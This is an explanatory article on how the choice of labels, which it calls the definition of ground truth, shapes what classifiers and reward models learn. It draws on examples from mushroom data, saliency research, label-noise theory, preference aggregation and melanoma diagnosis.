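# How definitions of ground truth shape what reward models and classifiers learn

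## What is a definition of ground truth?

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. A label is an answer recorded for a case, such as "spam" for an email, "malignant" for a scan, or "hateful" for a post. A classifier is a model that assigns a new case to a category or gives the probability that the case belongs to it. In training, a program adjusts the classifier so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. In testing, developers compare the classifier's answers with labels that they didn't use in training.

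Chatbots need a different kind of label, because a request for advice has no single correct reply. Developers show two replies to a rater (anyone who assigns labels, from a crowd worker to a surgeon) and record which one the rater prefers as a preference label. They use many of these labels to train a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well.

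Somebody decides what counts as the right answer before training begins, and the phrase "ground truth" makes that decision easy to miss. It conflates three things. The construct is the property the developers want the model to track, such as illness, harm or helpfulness, which may not be directly observable. The definition of ground truth is the full rule used in practice to assign a label to each case. The label is the value recorded in the dataset.

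The UCI Machine Learning Repository's widely used *Mushroom* dataset (1987) holds 8,124 descriptions of gilled mushrooms, covering features such as cap colour, odour and gill size, each labelled "e" for edible or "p" for poisonous. The construct is presumably whether a mushroom will poison the person who eats it. But the samples are hypothetical, drawn from the entries on 23 species in an Audubon Society field guide, which sorted them into definitely edible, definitely poisonous, and "of unknown edibility and not recommended". Whoever prepared the dataset combined the unknown class with the poisonous one. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, point out that the file doesn't record which mushrooms were unknown, so nobody knows how many published results would be different if the three classes had been kept separate. A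 classifier that gets every row right has learned to separate the mushrooms the guide lists as definitely edible from all the others, which is different from recognising the poisonous ones.

### From the ground to the dataset

In *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, Woodhouse (2021) finds "ground truth" in a poem of 1833, where it means a fundamental truth. He finds its technical sense in American intelligence documents on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964. Analysts wanted to know what was actually at the spot shown in an aerial image, and one document required hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, photographs of the target, and airport logs. Civilian remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, was using the term by 1965, and *Ground truth to fake geographies* (Gil-Fournier and Parikka, 2020) follows it from there into machine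 vision. By Woodhouse's count, about 6,000 articles in remote sensing and more than 22,000 in computer science and engineering have used the term.

The phrase "ground truth" came with the assumption that going to look settles the matter. Woodhouse accepts the term for clear-cut categories such as crops, where the best way to tell whether a field holds wheat is to stand in it, but would retire it almost everywhere else. Weather stations on the Greenland ice sheet, for instance, measure how much sunlight the surface reflects over at most 346 square metres, while one satellite pixel covers about 214,000. A drone survey found that the stations overstated the reflectivity of the wider area by up to 10%, although researchers had often blamed discrepancies between the two on the satellite. The term fits forest canopy height even less well, because foresters define that height in at least seven ways,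 such as the mean of all the trees or the mean of the hundred tallest per hectare, and the results for the same stand can differ by several metres.

Much of what developers now ask classifiers and reward models to detect, such as the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply, can't be inspected directly. In this respect it is closer to the height of a forest canopy than to the presence of wheat in a field, which a visitor can confirm by looking.

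### Six choices

How such a definition comes about is easiest to see from inside a laboratory. Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, reports on fieldwork with a European group working on saliency detection, the task of finding the part of a picture that draws the eye. The topic had stalled for years. People disagree about what draws the eye, and without agreed labels nobody could train an algorithm on ordinary photographs or score one. In 2007 a team led by Liu produced the labels, and in doing so made the six choices that any definition of ground truth contains:

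1. The property named. Liu's team replaced "anything that first attracts attention" with "the one object that first attracts attention", which gave them a question with a single answer.
2. The cases included. They collected 130,099 images from internet forums and search engines and kept the 20,840 that, in their view, contained only one salient object. Cluttered pictures never reached a rater.
3. The evidence seen. The raters looked at a picture and marked what they thought stood out. Recordings of eye movements would have been different evidence for the same property, much as a biopsy is different evidence from a doctor's inspection.
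4. The judge. Three workers marked each image in the first round, and nine others marked the images that went on to a second.
5. The categories and instructions. Workers drew a rectangle around the most salient object. Everything outside it became background, including whatever came a close second.
6. The way judgements are combined. The team kept an image only if its three rectangles had at least 80% of their pixels in common, which left about 13,000. For 5,000 of these they then averaged the nine new rectangles. The pictures on which people disagreed most had dropped out before any algorithm saw the data.

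Other laboratories adopted the dataset along with its definition. By 2013 the three researchers whom Jaton followed had concluded that saliency algorithms worked well only on unusually tidy photographs. They wanted an algorithm that could handle several objects, pay attention to faces and rank things by importance, but no existing labels would let them build it. So they made their own dataset of 800 images, 632 of them with human faces, and paid 30 workers a total of about $950 to mark them. Both principle and cost shaped their choices. They were wary of photographs of well-known basketball players because a worker might mark a face merely from recognising it. To save money, they had the workers draw rectangles instead of exact outlines, which would have taken too long, and then spent a week tracing the outlines themselves.

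A later paper, *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (Jaton, 2021), calls this activity "ground-truthing" and divides it into defining the problem, collecting the data and labelling the targets. These three steps cover the list above in less detail. Jaton also argues that ground-truthing is unavoidable, relying on Tom Mitchell's 1980 result that a learning system with no bias can do no better on new cases than look them up among the old ones. That stretches Mitchell's point, which concerned the assumptions a learner needs in addition to labelled examples. But the conclusion holds without Mitchell's result, because an algorithm's output can't be right or wrong unless something outside the algorithm marks one output as correct. Jaton observes that even methods that learn without labels usually need a labelled benchmark to convince people that they work.

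Changing only the categories can greatly change a classifier's score. *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (Barrett, Balme, Woods and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier of Martian terrain, meant to help choose a rover's landing site, that scored 74% with 14 terrain types and 92% with 5 coarser ones. The measure is intersection over union: the area that the model and human labellers both assign to a class, divided by the area that either assigns to it, averaged over the classes. Both scores come from the final run of a single model, although Högberg and colleagues, who cite them, attribute the higher one to a newly trained classifier. Similar kinds of ground shade into one another, and most of the model's errors were confusions between similar types, so merging those types turned the errors into correct answers. Whether 92% is the better description depends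 on whether the rover's drivers need the distinctions that the merger removed.

### Where labels come from

Högberg and colleagues sort ground truths by four usual sources. Even with instruments, which look the most objective of the four, someone has to decide where to point them and what the readings will count as. One catalogue of impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if the archive held images of the place from before and after the impact. Some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because no camera had passed over in time.

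Experts supply the labels when labelling requires specialist training. For example, neurologists spend hours marking regions on images of brain slices. But radiologists disagree with one another, and the same radiologist may read the same scan differently on another day. In *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg (2025) interviewed and observed people building medical AI and found that they considered the quality of the experts' judgement as well as practical matters, such as the age and technical properties of the data.

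Crowds are a cheaper source of labels. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped label ImageNet, the image collection behind some of the large advances in computer vision, by confirming whether a picture showed a given thing. ImageNet included a picture if enough workers agreed that it did. This procedure was based on the assumption that people from very different places would understand the categories in the same way. Preference labels can come from a far smaller group. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3, and its researchers warned that the group did not represent the people the model would affect.

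With synthetic data, the developers know the answer because they put it there. Researchers have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans, for example, to test how well radiologists and software find them. But somebody had to decide what the artificial nodules look like, so a detector that finds all of them may still miss real nodules that look different.

### Constructed, but not arbitrary

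Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is constructed, and that any dataset is one of several that people could have made for the same task. They use the term "situated reliability" to mean that a model trained on a dataset is reliable only within some context.

Högberg and colleagues argue that anyone who retraces how a dataset was made, and by whom, will find points at which a different choice would have produced different labels. Many practitioners would say instead that a good dataset simply records facts, such as that a tumour was malignant or a field was wheat. The paper cites disagreements among medical specialists as evidence against treating experts as oracles or neutral sensors. It also argues that more data cannot remove the dependence on choices. In response to the complaint that documenting all this is too much work, Högberg and colleagues accept that it is work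 but say the labels are not worth much without it.

The reply supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Labels can depend on choices and still be wrong about facts. A poisonous mushroom is poisonous however it is labelled. Foody's *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* uses simulations to show that errors in reference labels can push a classifier's apparent accuracy far from its real accuracy, a calculation that makes sense only if some answers are right. This is a reason to distinguish error from mismatch. Error occurs when a rater misapplies a definition, and better raters or more of them will reduce it. If the definition itself picks out something other than the construct it is meant to capture, the problem is mismatch, which even flawless labelling won't fix. The thesis is strongest as a criticism of mismatch, and that criticism doesn't require doubting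 objective truth.

A ground truth can also be constructed without being arbitrary, though the two ideas are easily confused. Jaton's article *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, calls these datasets "limited and arbitrary"; the 2021 paper more carefully describes choices that are "arbitrary (but justifiable)". If a choice can be justified, "arbitrary" is probably the wrong word for it. Even for a property as plain as height, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) ask in *Measurement and Fairness* whether hair or shoes should count, and whether standing height means much for a person who uses a wheelchair. Someone has to settle these points, so a recorded height is constructed. But a designer who sets a kitchen counter by the standing height of a wheelchair user has made a mistake, because the counter would not serve its purpose. Similarly, labelling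 the unknown mushrooms as poisonous suits a forager deciding what to eat, but would badly mislead a chemist who wanted to know which visible traits go with toxins.

Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. A measurement can be perfectly reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when repeated, and still capture the wrong thing. One statistical model of teaching quality was clearly unreliable, because it gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

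Jacobs and Wallach break validity into seven aspects. Face validity is whether the measurements look plausible. Content validity is whether the definition covers the whole construct and nothing else. Convergent validity is whether the measurements agree with other trusted measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is whether they avoid capturing a different one. Predictive validity is whether they predict related facts that were not used in the measurement, and hypothesis validity is whether they support what researchers already have reason to believe. Consequential validity concerns what happens to people when institutions act on the measurements.

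COMPAS scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition includes false arrests and omits every crime that led to no arrest, so it falls short on content. Comparing the scores with another tool's might not expose the fault, because a second tool that also relied on arrests would probably agree with the first. Validity of this kind is always a matter of degree and has to be argued for with several sorts of evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that people who evaluate AI systems have so far paid it limited attention.

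All of this is harder when people disagree about the construct itself. Jacobs and Wallach use fairness as their example. People who share an understanding of fairness may still disagree about how to measure it, which is a dispute about method. Often, though, they understand fairness differently, and then the dispute is about values, even if both sides argue in formulas that the people affected cannot follow. Harm and helpfulness seem contested in the same way. No single definition of a contested construct can satisfy everyone, so Jacobs and Wallach ask whoever builds a measure to state which understanding it puts into practice.

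## What does a model learn from its labels?

The mathematical definition of fitting implies that a classifier learns to estimate how probable a label is for a given case. What the developers care about, such as illness or harm, affects the estimate only to the extent that it affected the labels.

### The probability of a label

A yes-or-no classifier gives each case a score s between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability of "yes". The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln s if the recorded label is "yes" and −ln(1 − s) if it is "no". The penalty for a score of 0.9 is 0.11 when the label is "yes" and 2.30 when it is "no", so cross-entropy heavily penalizes scores that confidently contradict the label.

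Now take all the cases with the same input, and let q be the share of them whose label is "yes". If the classifier gives them all the score s, the average penalty is

−q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s)

The slope of this curve is −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s). Setting it to zero gives q(1 − s) = (1 − q)s, so s = q. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is its lowest point. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) reaches the same answer by splitting the average penalty into two parts. The first depends only on q, so training can't change it. The second measures the distance between s and q, and is zero only when they are equal. The result also holds for more than two categories, and for a squared-error penalty.

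This calculation does not include the construct, which is what the labels are meant to measure. If the labels are biopsy results, q is the rate of positive biopsies among lesions that look like this one. If they are doctors' opinions, q is the rate at which doctors call such lesions malignant.

The result describes an ideal case, with unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to give every kind of input its own score. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) notes that a classifier trained on few examples may be far from this ideal, but more data brings its scores closer to q.

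What a model learns can depend heavily on the choice of labels. Suppose a clinic has both a biopsy result and a doctor's opinion for each of 200 skin lesions, half of them faint and half dark.

| | Malignant by biopsy | Malignant by doctor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faint lesions | 30 | 10 |
| 100 dark lesions | 20 | 50 |

If two classifiers use only a lesion's shade as input, the one trained on biopsy results will approach a score of 0.30 for faint lesions and 0.20 for dark ones. The one trained on doctors' labels will approach 0.10 and 0.50, which reverses the ranking. If the clinic can follow up only 100 patients, the first classifier will select 100 with faint lesions, of which 30 are malignant by biopsy, and the second will select 100 with dark lesions, of which 20 are malignant.

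Collecting more lesions of the same kinds doesn't help. With 100 faint lesions, the doctors' rate of 10% has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. With 10,000, the error would be 0.3 points, but the doctor-trained classifier would still be wrong about the biopsies. An ordinary test wouldn't expose the problem either, because each classifier does better on the kind of label it was trained on. On doctors' labels, the doctor-trained classifier has an average penalty of 0.51 and the biopsy-trained classifier 0.68. On biopsy labels, the penalties are 0.73 and 0.56.

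### Random and systematic error

Not every difference between label and construct does this sort of damage. Let p be the probability that a lesion of a given appearance really is malignant, and suppose that a careless clerk enters the wrong label with probability e, whatever the lesion looks like. The label "malignant" can then arise in two ways. Either the lesion is malignant and the clerk copies the result correctly, or it is benign and the clerk slips. Adding the two gives

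q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

When e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so a lesion with a higher p also gets a higher q. With e = 0.2, the biopsy rates of 30% and 20% become scores of 38% and 32%, which are closer together but in the same order.

The scores themselves are no longer trustworthy, though. Every probability except one half moves towards one half. A clinic that wanted to refer every patient with at least a 10% risk would have to set its cut-off at 26%. At a 10% cut-off it would refer everybody, because no score could fall below 20%.

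Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general formula. Let m be the probability that a true positive gets a negative label, and f the probability that a true negative gets a positive one. Then q = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p), where m and f may both depend on the input. What survives training depends on how they vary:

- If m and f differ but are the same for every input, the order of the cases survives so long as m + f is below 1. Only the right cut-off moves, which is why *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) treats ranking as a comparatively safe task.
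- If m and f are equal but vary from one input to the next, always below one half, the classifier still puts each case on the correct side of 50%. The order can change. A lesion with p = 0.2 and an error rate of 40% gets a score of 0.44, and overtakes a lesion with p = 0.3 and no errors.
- If m and f vary freely, neither the order nor the yes-or-no answer is safe.

Menon and colleagues prove that the order also stays the same, under some further conditions, when errors are most common among the cases whose true answer is most uncertain. This is somewhat reassuring for people who rely on human raters, because that pattern seems to describe honest raters who struggle with hard cases, though it doesn't describe raters who are misled by something in particular.

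The doctors in the example could be of that kind. Suppose they miss 20 of the 30 malignant faint lesions, catch all 20 malignant dark ones, and wrongly label 30 of the 80 benign dark ones malignant. Their labels are informative within each shade, since a malignant lesion is more likely than a benign one to be labeled "malignant". But the ranking between shades reverses because the errors depend on shade. Instruments can err in the same way. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, have missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

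A better training method cannot always remove the error that wrong labels cause. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) compares the best possible classifier for the recorded labels with the best possible classifier for the true ones. More data helps where the two agree, but no amount of data removes the error that remains where they disagree. If there are two categories and the labels may point to the wrong answer in up to a tenth of cases, no method that has only those labels can guarantee an error rate within five percentage points of the best achievable.

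The same paper, subtitled "Ignorance Is Bliss", proves that training as if the labels were clean is nearly the best that any method can do in this worst case. A simple classifier trained this way achieved the best results to date on a benchmark of images with noisy labels. More complex methods can't do much better in the worst case, partly because the labels contain no sign of where they are wrong. To do better, developers need information from outside the dataset, such as biopsies for a sample of the lesions, or a justified assumption about how the doctors go wrong.

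### More labels and more inputs

When label errors are systematic, collecting more labels or giving a classifier more information about each case can make it worse, though both are common remedies for poor performance.

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) studies attempts to make a classifier fairer by choosing which cases to label next. Its first dataset, from the 1994 American census, labels whether each person earned more than $50,000. About a third of the men did, and a tenth of the women. An employer might use this label as a proxy for something else, such as whose skills merit a high income. The researchers simulated such a construct by switching randomly chosen women from "no" to "yes" until both sexes had the same share of "yes" labels. They then trained a classifier on the recorded incomes, starting with 10 people and adding labels one at a time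 up to a budget of 200, using a method that chose people partly to narrow the gap between the sexes.

The classifier was more accurate for women than for men when measured against the recorded incomes, and the gap narrowed as labels came in. Against the simulated construct, however, it was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. A team with only the recorded labels would have concluded that the classifier needed to improve for men and that adding labels was improving it.

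The second dataset held 1,471 tweets, each labeled as offensive or not by about ten crowd workers. For each tweet, Li and colleagues kept only the label from the worker whose accuracy was most skewed against African American English. Their reference was an earlier set of labels from workers who had been told to consider context. As the training set grew, the gap in accuracy between the dialects shrank towards zero when measured against the selected labels, but grew when measured against the reference labels.

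Both set-ups were designed to show the effect. The first assumes that men and women are equally deserving, and the second is a worst case. The experiments therefore show that more data can mislead in this way, but they don't show how often it does. Li and colleagues also stress that nobody can detect label bias from the data alone, because the bias is a relation between the labels and a construct that the data may not contain.

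*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding inputs can make a model worse, which is surprising because one might expect the model to ignore any input that doesn't help. Its main example is a court that wants to predict who will reoffend but has records only of arrests.

Suppose police make an arrest for half of the offences in a heavily policed neighbourhood and a tenth of those elsewhere. Two people have two past arrests each, which suggests about 4 past offences for the resident of the heavily policed neighbourhood and about 20 for the other person. If their offending then moves halfway back towards an average of 8, they will commit 6 and 14 offences in the next period, and police will arrest them 3 and 1.4 times on average. A model that predicts arrests therefore becomes more accurate when it learns to use the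 neighbourhood, but this raises the score of the person who offends less.

The theorem behind the example compares a model that uses some inputs X with one that also uses an extra input Z. Both learn to predict the proxy label, and the question is which has the smaller average squared error on the construct. Adding Z changes that error by

G − 2C

Here G is the drop in the proxy's unexplained variance when Z is added, which can't be negative. C is the average covariance between the larger model's prediction and the construct, among cases with the same X. If the proxy is the construct, C equals G, the change is −G, and adding Z helps. If C is zero or negative, adding Z does harm whenever it changes the predictions.

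This means that a single input that enters the prediction linearly is better left out if, among cases with the same X, it is unrelated to the construct or related to it in the opposite direction from its relation to the proxy. Even a relation in the same direction may not be enough. The formula implies that the input helps only if its covariance with the construct is more than half its covariance with the proxy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that extra inputs don't hurt when the proxy is the construct plus independent noise.

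One test used records of 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and a larger model also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The smaller model did better when they assumed that, at the same age and arrest record, people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend. The larger model did better when they assumed those people were more likely to reoffend by a large enough margin. The records can't show which assumption is right.

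The second test used a measure closer to the construct. Its data covered patients whom hospitals might enrol in a programme of extra care, and the label was future health spending. One model had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other had 128, all describing current health. The researchers checked both against whether each patient had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of these patients, and it also selected more Black patients. This is better evidence than the simulation, but the data were a synthetic copy made to protect confidentiality, and a chronic disease is recorded only if somebody diagnoses it.

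### From preferences to scores

Reward models learn from comparisons, but much the same mathematics applies. Developers usually link a reward model's scores to raters' choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The probability that the rater prefers B is exp(b) over the same sum. Dividing the first by the second gives P/(1 − P) = exp(a − b), and taking logarithms gives

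a − b = ln(P/(1 − P))

The difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds that a rater prefers the first reply. Only differences matter, since adding 10 to every score would leave these odds unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard formulation. The training penalty is cross-entropy, with "the rater preferred A" as the label. The earlier derivation therefore applies to any single pair, and P approaches the share of comparisons that A wins.

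If 70% of raters prefer A, the difference in reward between A and the other reply approaches ln(0.7/0.3), or +0.85. Suppose the laboratory then rewrites its instructions, perhaps to put more weight on brevity, and only 40% prefer A. The difference now approaches ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The sign has flipped, even though neither set of raters may have made any mistakes. Training a chatbot on the second reward model would therefore push it away from replies like A instead of towards them.

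How developers combine raters' judgements also affects what the model learns. Fang and colleagues note that standard practice reduces a split vote to a single majority label. A 51% preference and a 99% preference then look identical in the data, and in both cases the formula fits better the further apart the two replies' scores are, so only the limits of training keep the gap from growing. Soft labels avoid this by keeping the share of raters on each side. But with only one score per reply, a difference of 0.85 could mean either that every rater was unsure and leaned towards A, or that 70% were certain of A and 30% were certain of B.

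### Raters who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instructions they followed, or how tired they were. When developers pool the comparisons, they in effect combine raters' preferences under a voting rule, usually one they didn't choose.

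Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The developers compare every pair equally often. Each row below gives the share of comparisons a reply wins, and the last column gives the scores that best fit these shares, with A set at zero.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.31 |
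| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Raters prefer A to each rival by 60 to 40, yet the reward model gives B the highest score. Its scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A.

No set of scores could have matched all three results. A's two victories by the same margin imply that B and C are equally good, but every rater prefers B to C. Training therefore settles on the compromise that minimizes the penalty. At that minimum, the penalty's slope with respect to each reply's score is zero, so the reply's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. A reply's predicted total rises with its score, so the reply with more total wins gets the higher score. Ranking candidates by their average win rate is an old voting rule called the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that reward models of this kind follow it.

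The proof assumes that every pair appears equally often, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which restates the result, warns that the result may fail otherwise. The ranking also depends on which replies are in the pool. If the developers had compared only A and B, A would have scored 0.41 higher. Adding C, which no rater ranks first, puts B ahead. Raters can also change the ranking by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 0.4 and A would come first.

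B is not obviously the wrong winner. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last, and some people would call B the fairer choice. A more serious worry is that comparisons record which reply a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about grants for low-income students, but a minority badly need that information. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out because the majority's preference wins, even though it is mild.

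Comparisons between replies cannot always show which reply is better on average, however they are analyzed. Suppose reply A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, reply B is worth +3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, an average of +1. In another, B is worth +1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Raters in both populations split evenly between A and B, so the data are identical, even though B is better on average in the first population and A is better in the second.

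As with classifiers, disagreement among raters can be harmless. If raters' values differ from the average only by independent noise with the same distribution for every reply, the scores rank the replies by average value. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) also points out that enough comparisons from a single kind of rater would recover that rater's values, up to a constant. For a mixture of people who may each contribute one anonymous comparison, it describes sorting them into groups and estimating a score for each group as hopeless.

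Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured how using two definitions affects a single reward model. They used a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and honesty and others by harmlessness. Most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained versions of Llama 2 7B, a small language model, as reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

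The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs. The one trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts. The one trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs. These results are for reward models, not finished chatbots, and the relabelling made the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness sharper than it was in the original data. But all three used the same underlying model, so the difference between 52.4% and 3.7% comes from what the labels meant and which prompts they covered.

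As a remedy, the researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, so that a wide range signals disagreement. When they ranked replies by the bottom 1% of the range, one version ranked the harmful reply higher in only 13.4% of pairs. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on the same mixed labels. That version doesn't require information about which standard produced which label, but it replaces the Borda count with a rule that ranks a reply some raters would strongly object to below one that nobody minds much.

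## Does it matter whether a biopsy or a doctor decides the label?

Researchers in Germany have made much the same comparison as in the imaginary clinic with 200 skin lesions, but with real ones. In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) took 804 close-up images, half of melanomas and half of moles, and gave each image two labels. One was the biopsy result, from a pathologist who examined tissue from the lesion under a microscope. The other came from dermatologists at nine university hospitals, who answered online questionnaires. About 21 of them classified each image as melanoma or mole, and the majority answer became the label.

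The two labels differed on 277 images, about a third of the total. The majority labeled 141 of the 402 melanomas as moles and 136 of the 402 moles as melanomas.

The team then trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on each kind of label and tested it on both kinds. The test used 384 of the images, all held out from training, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training labels | Accuracy on dermatologists' labels | Accuracy on biopsy labels |
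|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.03% | 64.24% |
| Biopsy | 64.53% | 73.80% |

In this experiment, each network learned the definition it was given. Accuracy falls by 10.8 points when the dermatologist-trained network is tested against biopsy labels, and by 9.3 points when the biopsy-trained network is tested against dermatologists' labels. Hekler and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind are highly sensitive to label noise, and that developers should train them on biopsy-verified images. The table doesn't establish the second point, because someone who took the dermatologists' majority as the truth could use it to argue that training on biopsy labels makes a classifier worse. The case for biopsy labels has to rest on other grounds, mainly that a pathologist sees the cells, whereas these dermatologists saw only a picture of the surface.

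The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how far each network took on its own definition. In the test set the labels agreed on 250 images (65.1%) and conflicted on 134 (34.9%). Let a be the share of the agreed images that a network got right, and d the share of the conflicting images on which it sided with its training labels. Any answer on a conflicting image is right under one label and wrong under the other, so

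0.651a + 0.349d = accuracy on the network's own kind of label

0.651a + 0.349(1 − d) = accuracy on the other kind

This gives a = 80% and d = 65% for the dermatologist-trained network, and a = 79% and d = 63% for the biopsy-trained network. The two networks were about equally accurate where the definitions agreed, and each followed the definition it was trained on in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they conflicted.

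A better network wouldn't have closed the gap. A network that imitated the dermatologists perfectly would score 100% on their labels but only 65.1% on the biopsies, less than one point above the real network's score.

Judged against the biopsies, the dermatologists recognised 71.8% of the melanomas in the test set and 58.7% of the moles. The network trained on their labels recognised 69.7% and 59.1%. It seems to have learned their tendency to mistake moles for melanomas. Hekler and colleagues also suspect that it learned a systematic error, so "noise" is a slightly misleading word for what it picked up.

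The study is small and covers only one type of network. More importantly, it includes only lesions that looked worrying enough to biopsy. This leaves out obviously harmless moles, so dermatologists and pathologists probably disagree on far fewer than a third of the lesions seen in an ordinary clinic.

### How firm is a biopsy?

A biopsy label is also a doctor's opinion. The largest study of how pathologists read skin biopsies grew out of its first author's own biopsy, which received three interpretations ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. For that study, *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) sent 187 American pathologists 48 slides each from a pool of 240, and grouped their diagnoses into five classes by the treatment each would call for. A panel of three experienced specialists supplied the reference diagnosis.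 At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again without being told they were the same.

| Class | Typical diagnosis | Suggested treatment | Agreement with the panel | Same class on second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | None | 92% | 77% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | Remove with a margin under 5 mm | 25% | 35% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, or melanoma that has not invaded | Margin of 5 mm to 1 cm | 40% | 60% |
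| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | Margin of 1 cm or more | 43% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | Margin of 1 cm or more, perhaps further treatment | 72% | 83% |

Two pathologists looking at the same slide chose the same class 55% of the time. Elmore and colleagues also tried two other reference diagnoses, the most common answer among the participating specialists and the most common answer among all participants. Disagreement stayed above 40% in the three middle classes whichever reference they used, and there is no biological test to determine which reference was right.

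These figures overstate the disagreement in daily practice. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult cases, while most biopsied lesions are harmless moles. After correcting for this, they estimate that a panel would confirm about 83% of diagnoses. The participants also had only one slide per case and couldn't order extra stains or ask a colleague. Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring classes, and some of these would disappear if the only options were melanoma and mole.

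A later German study, by many of the same researchers as the 2020 experiment, lets us compare dermatologists and pathologists on the same lesions. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight pathologists to classify 792 lesions that hospital doctors had removed because they might be melanoma. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 that the panel labelled non-invasive melanoma. The panel's label differed from the hospital pathologist's in 15% of cases and from the dermatologist's first impression in 33%. By this measure the biopsy gives the more reliable label, though an all-pathologist panel somewhat favours pathologists.

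On 72 lesions, fewer than five of the eight pathologists agreed on a diagnosis, so the most experienced one decided the label. That pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and non-invasive melanoma least often. Of the 72 lesions, 37 entered the dataset as invasive melanomas. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that an adjudicator's label is one more expert's opinion, because another adjudicator might have chosen differently. Here, one pathologist's diagnostic habits determined the labels for 9% of the lesions, the ones on which the panel was most divided.

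Some of this disagreement looks avoidable. At one hospital the panel overruled the local diagnosis in only 5.7% of cases, compared with 17% to 20% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. The hospital with the lower rate routinely stains suspicious samples for extra markers and has a second pathologist confirm every melanoma. Haggenmüller and colleagues recommend that at least two pathologists assess each case, but admit there may not be enough pathologists to do this.

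### Where to draw the line

Doctors and patients care about what a growth will do, and pathologists could agree perfectly on a label without knowing that. Adamson and Welch (2019) argue in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* that cancer has no gold standard for a machine to learn from. Healthcare IT News quotes their definition of cancer as "a tumor destined to cause symptoms", but a slide shows only what the cells looked like on the day of the biopsy. Finding a growth that meets the pathologist's definition of cancer but would never have caused symptoms or death is called overdiagnosis. More careful pathologists wouldn't remove this problem, because it comes from a mismatch between the label and the outcome.

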